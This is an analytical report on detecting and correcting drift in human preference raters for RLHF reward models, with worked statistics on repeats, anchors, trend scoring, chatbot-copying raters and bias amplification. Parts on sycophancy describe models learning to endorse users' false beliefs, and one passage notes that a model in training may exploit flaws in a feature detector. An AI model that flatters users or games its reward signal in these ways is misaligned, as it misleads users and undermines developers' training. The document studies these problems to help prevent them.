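| 24,000 (20 raters, four weeks) | 0.05 | 51–49 |

Ordinary labels are far more sensitive than repeats to drift in the whole pool, but changes in the outputs can look like drift in the raters. Suppose raters care only about accuracy throughout the campaign, but the analyst has measured only length. In month 1, longer outputs are no more accurate than shorter ones. By month 3, a new model's longer outputs tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.4 between length and accuracy. The estimated weight on length will rise from 0 to about 0.35, although no rater has changed. With 6,000 labels a week, this false drift will be highly statistically significant.

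Labels on the same pairs in both periods solve this, because everything about a pair that the analyst failed to measure stays the same. In the example at the start of this section, 35 labels moved toward the longer output and 15 away. The corresponding change in the log odds of choosing the longer output is

$$\ln\frac{35}{15} \approx 0.85$$

with a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 1.45. A pair that the rater once found evenly balanced would now go to the longer output 70% of the time. The interval is wide because only the 50 changed labels carry information. A sensible approach is to search for possible drift in the ordinary labels, where there is plenty of data, and then check whether the repeated pairs show it as well.

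### Why fatigue is hard to find

If fatigue shrinks all of a rater's weights together, the analyst can look for it by estimating a single multiplier for all the weights each week and checking whether it falls below 1. If the measured features predict choices fairly well, detecting a 20% fall in the multiplier takes about 2,600 labels in each period. But the weights will also seem to shrink if raters start paying attention to something the analyst hasn't measured.

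The method Wolfe and colleagues tested on simulated exam scores mostly missed fatigue, but its false-positive rate was close to the intended level for every kind of drift. A positive result from such an analysis is therefore more trustworthy than a negative one.

Repeats have a similar weakness. Suppose 20 raters who normally agree with themselves 75% of the time begin to guess on one pair in ten. Their self-agreement over a day or two falls to about 70%. The 20-rater plan collects 600 of these short-delay repeats in the first two weeks and 480 in the following eight weeks. With that many repeats, the chance of detecting the fall is about 40%. If the raters guess on one pair in five, self-agreement falls to 66%, and the chance of detecting the fall is about 90%.

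Easy anchors, whose reference labels are nearly certain, work much better. If raters began guessing on one pair in ten, their agreement with these labels would fall from 95% to 90.5%. With 600 such anchors at the start of the campaign and 600 at the end, the manager has about an 85% chance of noticing the drop.

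## Ruling out other causes of a change in labels

Even when a shift in the labels is too large to be chance, the raters' judgments may not have changed. The cause could be different outputs, new instructions, or a change in who does the labeling. A manager with a good log can check for some of these causes without collecting new labels.

| Cause | Effect on the labels | Evidence that separates it from drift |
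|---|---|---|
| Better outputs | A style wins more often because the outputs that use it have improved | The same raters choose as before on old pairs |
| More similar outputs | More near ties and less agreement | Old pairs get no more near ties than they did originally |
| New prompts | Rates shift with the mix of topics | The shift disappears within each type of prompt |
| Revised guidelines | A jump on one date, mostly in the qualities the new wording mentions | Raters who still use the old version don't move |
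| Staff turnover | The average moves toward the newcomers' tastes | Raters who worked in both periods haven't changed |
| Departure of weak raters | Choices look less random | The shift disappears when the week 1 figure includes only the raters who stayed |
| Raters using a chatbot | Labels move toward the chatbot's choices | Raters agree less on pairs where careful people would overrule the chatbot |

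Better outputs can change the labels because a preference is relative. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, not correct in any wider sense. If an old model's warm answers were vague and a new model's are warm and precise, raters will choose warm answers more often even though their taste hasn't changed.

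Developers revise guidelines to change what raters reward. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of automated text labeling, cites evidence that new guidelines alone can shift labels substantially. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers also check whether the answers are too sycophantic. If a developer added that instruction in week 5, flattering answers should start to lose that week. To measure the effect, the developer can give the new guidelines to a random half of the raters a week before the rest.

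Rater turnover can change the average even if no individual rater's judgments change. Suppose ten raters choose the longer output 45% of the time and ten others choose it 65% of the time, for an average of 55%. If six of the first ten leave, the average rises to 59%.

Losing weak raters can also hide drift. Suppose 15 careful raters choose the more accurate output 80% of the time and five others guess, so the pool's rate is 72.5%. If the five guessers then leave and the careful raters slip to 73%, the pool's rate hardly changes, although every remaining rater has become less accurate.

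### Llama 2's growing share of near ties

Several of these causes can operate at once, as Meta's work on *Llama 2* (2023) shows. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Raters chose the better of two outputs, then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The paper's appendix shows that the share of "negligibly better / unsure" answers rose sharply over the batches, while the share of strong preferences fell.

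Meta's explanation is that the model improved, so raters increasingly had to choose between two equally good outputs. This is plausible because each round of labeling used newer versions of the model. But the chart could look the same if raters had grown tired or more cautious.

A rater may label more pairs "negligible" because the outputs have become more alike or because the rater's threshold has changed. Suppose the quality gaps between paired outputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rater who calls any gap under 0.3 in either direction negligible will give that label to 24% of pairs. That share will rise to 38% if the standard deviation falls to 0.6, or if the outputs stay the same and the rater's threshold rises to 0.5.

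Rerating the first batch would tell these explanations apart. Raters who hadn't changed would again call about 24% of those pairs near ties, whereas raters with the wider threshold would call 38% near ties. Meta doesn't appear to have published such a test.

The accuracy of Meta's reward model doesn't settle the question either. On held-out helpfulness data, the model predicted the raters' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called one output significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. Real near ties would produce this gap, but so would raters who clicked "unsure" without reading, since no model could predict their choices.

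Other things also changed during the campaign. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added raters and the existing ones worked faster. The average conversation grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or parts of words), which gave raters more to read. Meta also asked raters to write simple prompts at first and harder ones later. Harder prompts could have made near ties rarer if often only one output succeeded, or more common if both often failed.

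Some projects make pairs more similar on purpose. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public voting site that concentrates votes on models of similar strength, because those are the hardest to rank. Comparing votes on the same pair of unchanged models, as Chen and colleagues did, removes this effect.

Meta's next project, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also collected new preference labels in each of its six rounds. The lowest category on its scale was "marginally better", which didn't mention being unsure. A difference in the rate of near ties between the two projects could therefore come from the scale's wording.

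### Raters who let a chatbot choose

The early measurements of chatbot use come from writing tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarize abstracts. A follow-up with 720 workers, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9% by asking workers not to use a language model and showing the text as an image so they couldn't copy it.

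More recent figures rely on what people report. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed answers that a language model seemed to have written. The survey counted researchers, so it doesn't measure how many workers used a language model. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions.

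No published study appears to have measured how often raters use chatbots to choose between two outputs. The rate could be lower than for writing tasks, because clicking on a choice takes little effort. But when the outputs are long, pasting them into a chatbot takes seconds and saves minutes of reading.

Accounts from paid raters suggest the problem is real, though they don't show how common it is. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for using AI. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Picking the worst output should be easy to detect, because it would push a rater's agreement with easy anchors below 50%.

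A rater's chatbot use can also grow gradually, and the resulting change in labels looks like drift. In interviews with New Scientist, relayed in HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a worker called "Carol" said she began by using AI to check her work against the guidelines, and that it then became easier to run everything through a language model. If a rater did this, their labels would move steadily toward the chatbot's preferences even though their own taste stayed the same.

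Software that detects AI writing can't help, because a preference label contains no writing. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, offer a test that needs only the labels. The developer first has a chatbot label the same pairs, then groups the pairs by the chatbot's choice. Within a group, the test compares how often two raters give the same label to the same pair with how often they give the same label to two different pairs:

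$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same pair}) - P(\text{agree across different pairs})$$

Careful raters notice some of the same things about a pair that the chatbot's label doesn't capture, so their score is positive. A rater who copies the chatbot gives the same answer for every pair in the group, and so agrees with a colleague no more often on the same pair than on different pairs.

This hypothetical example includes only pairs where the chatbot chose the longer output. A careful rater has a 90% chance of choosing the longer output on three-quarters of these pairs and a 10% chance on the rest. The table compares four raters with a careful colleague.

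| Rater | Agrees with the chatbot | Agrees with the colleague, same pair | Agrees with the colleague, different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every pair | 70% | 82% | 58% | 24 points |
| Copies the chatbot on half the pairs | 85% | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Copies the chatbot on every pair | 100% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Guesses on half the pairs | 60% | 66% | 54% | 12 points |

The score falls by the same amount whether a rater copies the chatbot's choices or guesses on half the pairs, so the manager also needs to check the rater's agreement with the chatbot, which rises if the rater is copying and falls if the rater is guessing. The score may not fall at all if the whole pool of raters drifts together toward something unrelated to the chatbot's choices.

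Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions behind the test on two sets of subjective labels with five language models, then simulated cheating raters. Across mixtures of honest and cheating raters, their test was the most robust of the methods they compared. But it works best when the developer runs it with the same chatbot the raters used, so it makes sense to try several popular ones. It also assumes that cheating raters copy the chatbot or guess on some pairs. A rater who reads the pair and combines their own view with the chatbot's is much harder to catch.

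A rater who has come to share the chatbot's taste would also score low. To distinguish this rater from one who copies the chatbot, the developer can add anchors containing a factual error that popular chatbots reliably miss but a careful person would catch. A rater who copies would fail these anchors, while one who shares the chatbot's taste should still notice the error.

### Trend scoring in exams

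Exam boards use trend scoring, in which current raters rescore old answers, to separate changes in raters from changes in test takers' answers. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) explain in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that a board needs this check whenever it reuses written questions. In *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections* (Li and Brown, 2013), raters rescored random samples of answers from one sitting of the exam when the same test was given again.

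If current raters give the old answers lower scores than the original raters did, the scoring has become harsher. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, the usual response is to adjust the new scores by the difference between the two groups' averages. This makes the scores comparable without requiring anyone to decide which group was right. Donoghue and Sgammato write that a board may instead have to treat the question as a different question the second time it is used or, in extreme cases, drop it.

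*A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, summarizes a 2019 study in which the cumulative effect of drift was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. But essay scoring had become slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. A small effect on total scores therefore doesn't rule out a shift in how raters judge a particular quality, and that shift is what matters for preference labels.

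Trend scoring works the same way with preferences. Suppose raters in week 1 chose outputs with bullet points over plain ones in 50% of pairs, and current raters choose them in 56% of the same pairs. The pairs haven't changed, so the six-point rise must come from the raters, their instructions, their working conditions, or chance.

A second label from week 1 makes the comparison more reliable. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend grouping answers by the score they first received, then comparing the later rescores in each group with second scores from the original occasion. In the bullet-point example, one such group is the pairs on which the first rater chose the plain output. If a second rater in week 1 chose bullet points on 30% of those pairs, and a rater in week 10 does so on 36%, the standard has moved by six percentage points on them. The 30% is ordinary disagreement between raters, which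 a manager without second labels might mistake for drift.

Trend scoring doesn't show why the current raters differ from the original ones. Exam boards often don't need to know, because they only want comparable scores, but a developer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. Drift from weeks of exposure to the work needs a different remedy than a change caused by staff turnover or a badly worded guideline.

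### Old and new pairs, veteran and fresh raters

The developer can have veteran raters, who have worked since week 1, and fresh raters both judge old and new pairs in the same week. The old pairs should be a random sample from week 1. The software mixes the old and new pairs in random order and gives each old pair to a veteran who hasn't seen it before.

Suppose the share of choices that favor bullet points rises from 50% in week 1 to 62% in week 10. The crossed design gives these results:

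| Raters in week 10 | Week 1 pairs | Week 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 56% | 62% |
| Fresh raters | 51% | 57% |

The veterans' row splits the rise of 12 points into two parts:

$$62 - 50 = \underbrace{(56 - 50)}_{\text{changed raters}} + \underbrace{(62 - 56)}_{\text{changed items}}$$

Six points come from the veterans now judging the week 1 pairs differently. The other six come from the new pairs, perhaps because the latest model uses bullet points where they help. Among fresh raters, the rate on week 1 pairs is close to the original 50%. This suggests that the veterans changed because of something they experienced on the job rather than something that affected everyone in week 10, such as revised guidelines.

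The split assumes that the effects of raters and items add. The fresh raters' results support this. They chose bullet points on 57% of the new pairs, six points above their rate on old pairs, and the veterans' rate was also six points higher on the new pairs. If the fresh raters had chosen bullet points on only 52% of the new pairs, the new outputs would have raised their rate by one point and the veterans' by six. Most of the rise would then depend on veterans reacting to the new outputs in a way that newcomers don't, and no single division between raters and items would be correct.

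These estimates are less precise than they look. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, assuming that each cell has one label per pair, each group has 20 raters, and two raters disagree on 30% of pairs.

| Comparison | Estimate | With 400 pairs per cell | With 1,000 pairs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' labels now and the original labels, week 1 pairs | 6 points | ±5 | ±3 |
| New pairs and old pairs, veterans | 6 points | ±7 | ±4 |
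| Veterans and fresh raters, week 1 pairs | 5 points | ±8 | ±7 |

With 400 pairs per cell, the developer can't be confident that the new pairs had any effect. With 1,000, both parts of the rise are distinguishable from zero, but the raters' part could be anywhere from about three to nine points. Both parts also depend on the 56%, so if that figure is two points too high by chance, the raters' part is two points too large and the items' part is two points too small.

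The comparison between veterans and fresh raters stays imprecise even with more pairs, because individual raters differ in taste. The table again assumes a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for these differences. Even with 50 raters in each group and 1,000 pairs, the margin of error would be about five points.

The veterans already label new pairs as part of their ordinary work, so a test with 1,000 pairs per cell needs 3,000 extra labels for the other three cells. At 20 comparisons an hour and $14 an hour, those labels take 150 hours and cost $2,100, plus the cost of recruiting and training the fresh raters.

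### Why fresh raters are an imperfect comparison

Fresh raters can't show exactly how the veterans would have judged the pairs without ten weeks of work. They probably use chatbots in daily life too. In a Gallup poll described in The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*, 45% of US employees used AI at work in the third quarter of 2025, and 10% used it every day. If outside use had raised everyone's liking for bullet points by three points, comparing the veterans' new labels with their original ones would include that rise, but comparing them with the fresh raters' labels would not, because both groups would have changed.

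Fresh raters may also know the guidelines less well than veterans do. If the guidelines favor bullet points for instructions and lists, the veterans' higher rate could come from having learned this rule. The developer can test the fresh raters again after two weeks. If they also reach 56% on week 1 pairs, quick learning is a better explanation than months of exposure, though a habit that forms quickly would produce the same result.

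If the guidelines have changed since week 1, the developer can give the old version to a random half of the fresh raters and the new version to the rest. The difference between the two groups' labels estimates the effect of the new wording on raters who are new to the guidelines. The effect on veterans may be smaller if they keep applying the rules they learned first.

Unless the developer randomly chose who would start later, fresh raters may come from a different population, especially if they work for another vendor or in another country. But a stable difference in taste affects old and new pairs alike, so the rise in their labels from 51% on old pairs to 57% on new ones still gives a second estimate of how much the new outputs changed the labels. This holds even if they aren't a good substitute for the veterans as they were in week 1.

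## Judging the damage and correcting it

Drift in raters' standards matters because it can change the behavior of a model trained on their labels. The size of a drift is a poor guide to the damage, since some drift averages out before it affects the model, while training can turn a drift of a few percentage points into a large change in behavior.

### When drift averages out

Suppose raters would normally choose outputs with a certain feature with probability $p_0$, and drift has changed that probability by $\delta$ in a fraction $f$ of the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the pooled preference as

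$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + \delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

If half the raters come to like headings 10 points more and the other half 10 points less, the average $\delta$ is zero and the pooled preference does not change. If most of the shifts go in one direction, a shift of $f\delta$ remains in the pooled preference.

Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar choices. This similarity leaves $f\delta$ unchanged but reduces the independent information in the labels. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and give one label each. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The pooled preference could then be far off by chance, in addition to any drift.

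The shift can also vary between kinds of prompt. An average shift of one point might come from a ten-point shift on the 10% of prompts in which a user is in distress, and none elsewhere. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are most concerned about this case. They suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer outputs that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, but does not measure drift in any rater. The hypothesis most directly predicts that this preference grows as a rater sees more disturbing content, which only companies with records of individual raters can test. But the formula for the pooled preference holds whatever causes the drift.

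### How training enlarges a small bias

Suppose raters don't care whether an answer ends with a line of encouragement, so the answer with that line wins 50% of the time. Halfway through the campaign they drift, and it wins 60% of the time from then on. The pooled preference is 55%. A reward model that fits this figure gives the encouraging line a bonus of

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

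The developer then trains the language model against this reward model. If $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the penalty for departing from the starting model, the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the feature by

$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda} = e^{0.20/0.1} \approx 7.4$$

for a coefficient of 0.1. If the starting model ends 20% of its answers with encouragement, the odds are 1 to 4. They rise to about 1.86 to 1, and the trained model ends about 65% of its answers that way. No rater ever had a strong preference for it, since even the drifted raters chose the plainer answer 40% of the time.

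The result depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the 55% exactly and gives the same bonus on every prompt. It also assumes that the rest of the reward has the same distribution among answers with and without encouragement, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training usually stops before that point, so the rise would probably be smaller. Developers who rescale their rewards can't compare their coefficient directly with the ones in the table.

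Because of this amplification, the reassuring results from exams don't carry over to preference labeling. In the study that Measurement Incorporated summarizes, drift moved students' final scores by less than a point. But an exam board only adds up its raters' scores and doesn't optimize a model against them, as a developer does with preference labels.

The formula also gives the drift that a developer can tolerate. The share of encouraging answers will stay at or below 25% only if the bonus stays below about 0.03, which means a pooled preference of at most 50.7%. A pool of 20 raters is too small to detect drift that small reliably, even with 24,000 labels from each half of the campaign. The developer should therefore also count features such as encouragement in the model's outputs before and after training. A rise shows which feature to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the raters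 drifted.

Fatigue that shrinks all of a rater's weights equally is easier to correct. Halving every reward difference has the same effect on the optimum as doubling the penalty coefficient, so a developer can compensate by lowering the coefficient. No value of the coefficient can undo a change in the weight of just one feature.

### The conditions for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when optimization makes a feature more common. Their subject is sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false belief, but the central result applies to any feature that an output either has or lacks. Let $p$ be the feature's share in the starting model. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ among outputs with the feature, and $m_0$ the average among outputs without it. At the optimum,

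$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The feature becomes more common only if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the starting model almost never or almost always produces it, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and its share hardly changes unless the reward difference is very large. In the worked example, $m_1$ is 7.4 times $m_0$, and the formula gives the same 45-point rise.

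The exponential gives extra weight to outputs with very high scores, particularly when the penalty is small. A feature can therefore spread even if outputs with it score worse on average, as long as a few score extremely well. With a large penalty, only the average scores matter.

Shapira and colleagues trace that difference in averages to the labels on pairs in which only one output has the feature. The difference depends on the average log odds in those pairs. Suppose that, in nine out of ten such pairs for one prompt, the encouraging answer wins 60% of the time. In the tenth, it is badly out of place and wins 1% of the time. The encouraging answer then wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log odds of winning are −0.09, so its average reward is lower. A manager who tracks only the win rate could get the direction of the effect wrong.

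Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. When they then generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This confirms the link between reward and behavior, but the experiment did not test whether the raters whose judgments trained those reward models had drifted.

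### Repeated rounds of labeling

Developers who relabel after each round of training hope that raters will correct the reward model's mistakes, but whether raters do so depends on how fast their own judgments are changing.

Let $e_n$ be the reward model's excess bonus for a feature after round $n$, and $d_n$ the excess bonus that the raters themselves would now give it. Both are relative to the standard that the developer wants. If each round of labels closes a fraction $a$ of the gap between the reward model and the raters, then

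$$e_{n+1} = e_n + a\,(d_n - e_n)$$

A round reduces the reward model's error only if the raters' drift is smaller than that error. The table starts from an excess bonus of 0.40 and assumes that each round closes half the gap between the reward model's bonus and the raters'. In the last row, the raters adapt to what they read, moving a quarter of the way toward the reward model's bonus each round.

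| Raters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Drift by 0.05 a round | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Adapt to the model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

New labels remove nearly all of the error when raters are steady. If raters keep drifting, the error falls for three rounds and then grows again, because the reward model is learning a standard that keeps moving away. Anyone who stopped checking during the early improvement would miss the later increase.

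Raters who adapt to the model's style end up meeting the reward model partway. If they close a fraction $b$ of the gap from their side each round, the error that remains is

$$e_{\text{final}} = e_0\,\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If labels correct the reward model twice as fast as the raters adapt, a third of the error becomes permanent. In the table, that third is 0.13, which is enough to raise the share of answers with the encouraging line from 20% to about 49% when the penalty coefficient is 0.1. If raters instead grow tired of the feature, $d_n$ is negative and the new labels overcorrect.

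Nobody appears to have measured $b$ for preference raters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) replaces human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model, so its simulated raters can't drift.

Correction can also slow when the error is largest. Labels provide little information about a feature unless only one output in the pair has it. If 65% of outputs have the feature, 46% of random pairs differ on it, but this share falls to 13% when 93% of outputs have the feature and 4% when 98% do. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) retrained a reward model over several rounds, with GPT-4.1 ranking the outputs in place of people. By the later rounds, almost every output had the unwanted feature, so the new pairs added little evidence in its favor. The feature's growth slowed in the fourth round and nearly stopped in the fifth, but the quality of the outputs also improved less. Including outputs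 from older models in each round would keep some contrast in the pairs.

A constant bias also compounds if the developer measures the penalty from the latest model instead of the original one. A bonus of 0.20 multiplies the odds of the encouraging line by 7.4 in each round, so its probability rises from 20% to 65% after the first round and to 93% after the second.

### Feedback and recalibration

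The usual response to drift is to tell the raters about it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists calibration tasks and periodic audits as the remedies. There is less evidence that these work than their popularity suggests.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tried feedback during live scoring of an essay from the Golden State Examination. They estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods and gave the results to table leaders, who interpreted them and reported back to their raters. The raters drifted toward the mean, but the planned comparison with a control condition failed, which Hoskens and Wilson attribute to contamination among the table leaders. The study therefore can't establish whether the feedback had any effect.

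*Getting on the Same Page* (Hartwell and Campion, 2016), a larger study from hiring, followed more than 100 interviewers through over 20,000 structured interviews across more than four years. Interviewers saw their own average rating alongside their colleagues' averages. Lenient interviewers then became stricter and severe ones more lenient, and the lenient ones changed more. Agreement between interviewers rose after the first round of feedback, but later results were more mixed, and the effect may fade with repetition. Some of the change might also have been regression to the mean.

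This kind of feedback is a poor fit for preference labels. It mainly corrects severity, which a forced choice already cancels. It also pulls raters toward the group's average, so if that average has drifted, the feedback will make the steady raters drift too.

Feedback would be more useful if it named the feature and compared raters with an outside reference. A manager might tell raters, for example, that they chose the longer output on 62% of a set of pairs, while a panel of experts chose it on 50%. Because feedback can shift raters' standards in unexpected ways, as it did in the experiments on rare targets, the manager should first give it to a random half of the teams, including their leaders, and then compare all the teams on anchor items that nobody discusses. Assigning whole teams avoids the contamination that spoiled Hoskens and Wilson's comparison.

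Recalibration sessions, in which raters practice on items with reference labels, have somewhat better support. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test*, the effect of one session lasted for days, which suggests that calibrating less often is unlikely to reduce accuracy and that accuracy may depend on the type of essay question. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011), 45 raters scored 75 practice essays and then 100 more, and those who did well on the first set tended to do well on the second. A calibration test is therefore useful for identifying weak raters, but this result doesn't show that calibration improves raters' scoring.

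For a preference campaign, a short practice session every week or two is a reasonable guess. It should use pairs with real trade-offs, because practice on easy pairs can't restore the weight raters give to a feature. The manager should check the result on different pairs, because raters may remember the answers from the session.

### Breaks, rotation and routing

Breaks help with fatigue, and the study of TOEFL raters supports sessions of about two hours. Breaks are unlikely to help a rater who has come to value warmth more, because that preference will remain after the break. The manager can use the labels to tell the two cases apart. If a shift grows during each day and is gone by the next morning, shorter sessions should help. If it persists overnight, the manager needs another remedy.

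Rotation is harder to assess. If exposure does change taste, moving raters between models would keep any one style from becoming a rater's norm. But it wouldn't reduce exposure to a habit that all the models share, such as frequent use of bullet points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that raters who rotate from safety labeling to preference labeling might bring the strain of safety work with them, though public evidence doesn't show that this has happened.

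A more precise option is to send work to people while they are doing well. Mou and colleagues built software that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were correct and gives cases to a machine when the expert's accuracy drops. It beat systems that ignore time in three tasks, but the experts were simulated, some with accuracy curves taken from real people. The method also works only if answers can be checked soon after they are given. Most preference labels have no correct answer, and a campaign's anchor items are too sparse to show when one rater is having a bad hour.

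### Removing or down-weighting raters

A manager may prefer to drop unreliable raters' labels, but this can change the data substantially. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many preference labels don't reflect real preferences. They looked for raters who gave conflicting scores to similar prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harm from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters scored harm about 13 points higher than the rest. Filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm classification on 18.6% of prompts.

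Inconsistency isn't always random noise, so filtering can shift the rating standard as well as clean the data. The result doesn't establish that the filtered labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. The scale's ceiling might produce part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

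Filtering by consistency also keeps a rater who moves to a new standard in week 3 and applies it consistently afterward, because their recent labels agree with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" passes every consistency check. Having raters relabel week 1 items in week 10 would catch the rater who changed standards, but would also flag one who has learned the guidelines.

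Down-weighting the late labels is a gentler correction. In the worked example, suppose the developer counts each late label as a quarter of an early one. The drifted labels then make up 20% of the total weight instead of 50%, the pooled preference falls from 55% to 52%, and the encouraging line appears in 36% of answers instead of 65%. The estimate is less precise, however, because the weighted labels carry about as much information as 74% of the original number.

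A third option changes how training interprets a choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the assumed rationality of labels, meaning how closely a choice is assumed to follow the rater's real preference. The researchers trained models on data with one to five biased choices for every unbiased one. The models still picked the more rational response more often than the untrained model did. Applying this method to drift would require a way to identify the affected labels.

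### Relabeling and adjusting

The most direct remedy is to replace doubtful labels by labeling the same pairs again. In the 20-rater plan, the second half of the campaign produces 27,000 labels on new pairs, and relabeling them all at the same pace and pay would cost $18,900. If the drift concerns only one feature, the developer can relabel only the pairs in which exactly one output has it. For a feature that appears in 20% of outputs, that is about 32% of pairs, and relabeling them would cost about $6,000.

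The choice of pairs to relabel must not depend on which answer won. Suppose a developer suspects that raters favor encouraging answers and relabels only the pairs those answers won. If the raters were indifferent, half the new labels will go the other way, and the encouraging answers' share of wins will fall from 50% to 25%. That creates a penalty of 1.1 on encouragement, more than five times the bonus in the worked example. This is a version of the selection problem that Donoghue and Sgammato describe in exam rescoring.

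Who should relabel depends on which standard is better. If the early standard was right, drifted raters can't restore it, so experts or fresh raters trained on the original guidelines should relabel the later pairs. If the new standard is better, the current raters should relabel the early pairs.

When relabeling costs too much, the developer can adjust for drift during training. If repeated pairs show that late labels give feature $f$ an extra weight $h$, the reward model can learn from late labels through

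$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + h\,[f(A) - f(B)]\big)$$

The extra term absorbs the drift, and the developer removes the term after training. In the worked example, $h$ is about 0.41, and the encouraging line's bonus returns to zero. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of $h$. Overestimating $h$ by 0.2 would leave a penalty of about 0.1, and with a coefficient of 0.1, the share of encouraging answers would fall from 20% to 8%. Underestimating it by the same amount would raise the share to 40%. A few hundred repeats are too few to estimate $h$ precisely enough to prevent such errors.

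Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward itself. Their correction subtracts just enough from outputs with the feature to stop it from becoming more common than in the starting model:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the worked example this is 0.20, which cancels the bonus exactly. The correction gives the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, out of all those that meet the condition. The paper does not test the correction in training, but it cites earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

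The correction suits features that the developer never wants more of, such as agreement with false beliefs. It would be wrong for warmth or length, because part of an increase in either may be deserved. The correction also needs software that can recognize the feature, and a model in training may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that wordiness and formatting habits are easier to detect and reduce in training than sycophancy.

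### Discounting old labels

Another approach gives recent labels more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their version, non-stationary DPO, gives a label from period $t$ the weight

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The most recent labels have a weight of 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a value used in several of their experiments, the weight halves about every 13 or 14 periods, and 100 periods of data carry roughly as much information as 39 equally weighted ones.

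Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated drift. In one test, the source of the labels switched from one reward model to another on a certain date. Ordinary DPO learned the outdated preferences when most labels came from before the switch, and the new method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately. In a second test, the labels shifted gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The new method scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Without drift, the two performed about equally well.

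These drifts were much larger than any likely in a pool of raters. In the reward-model test, discounting made little difference unless the preferred output had changed on more than 70% of pairs. A drift from 50% to 60% changes the net result on only one pair in ten.

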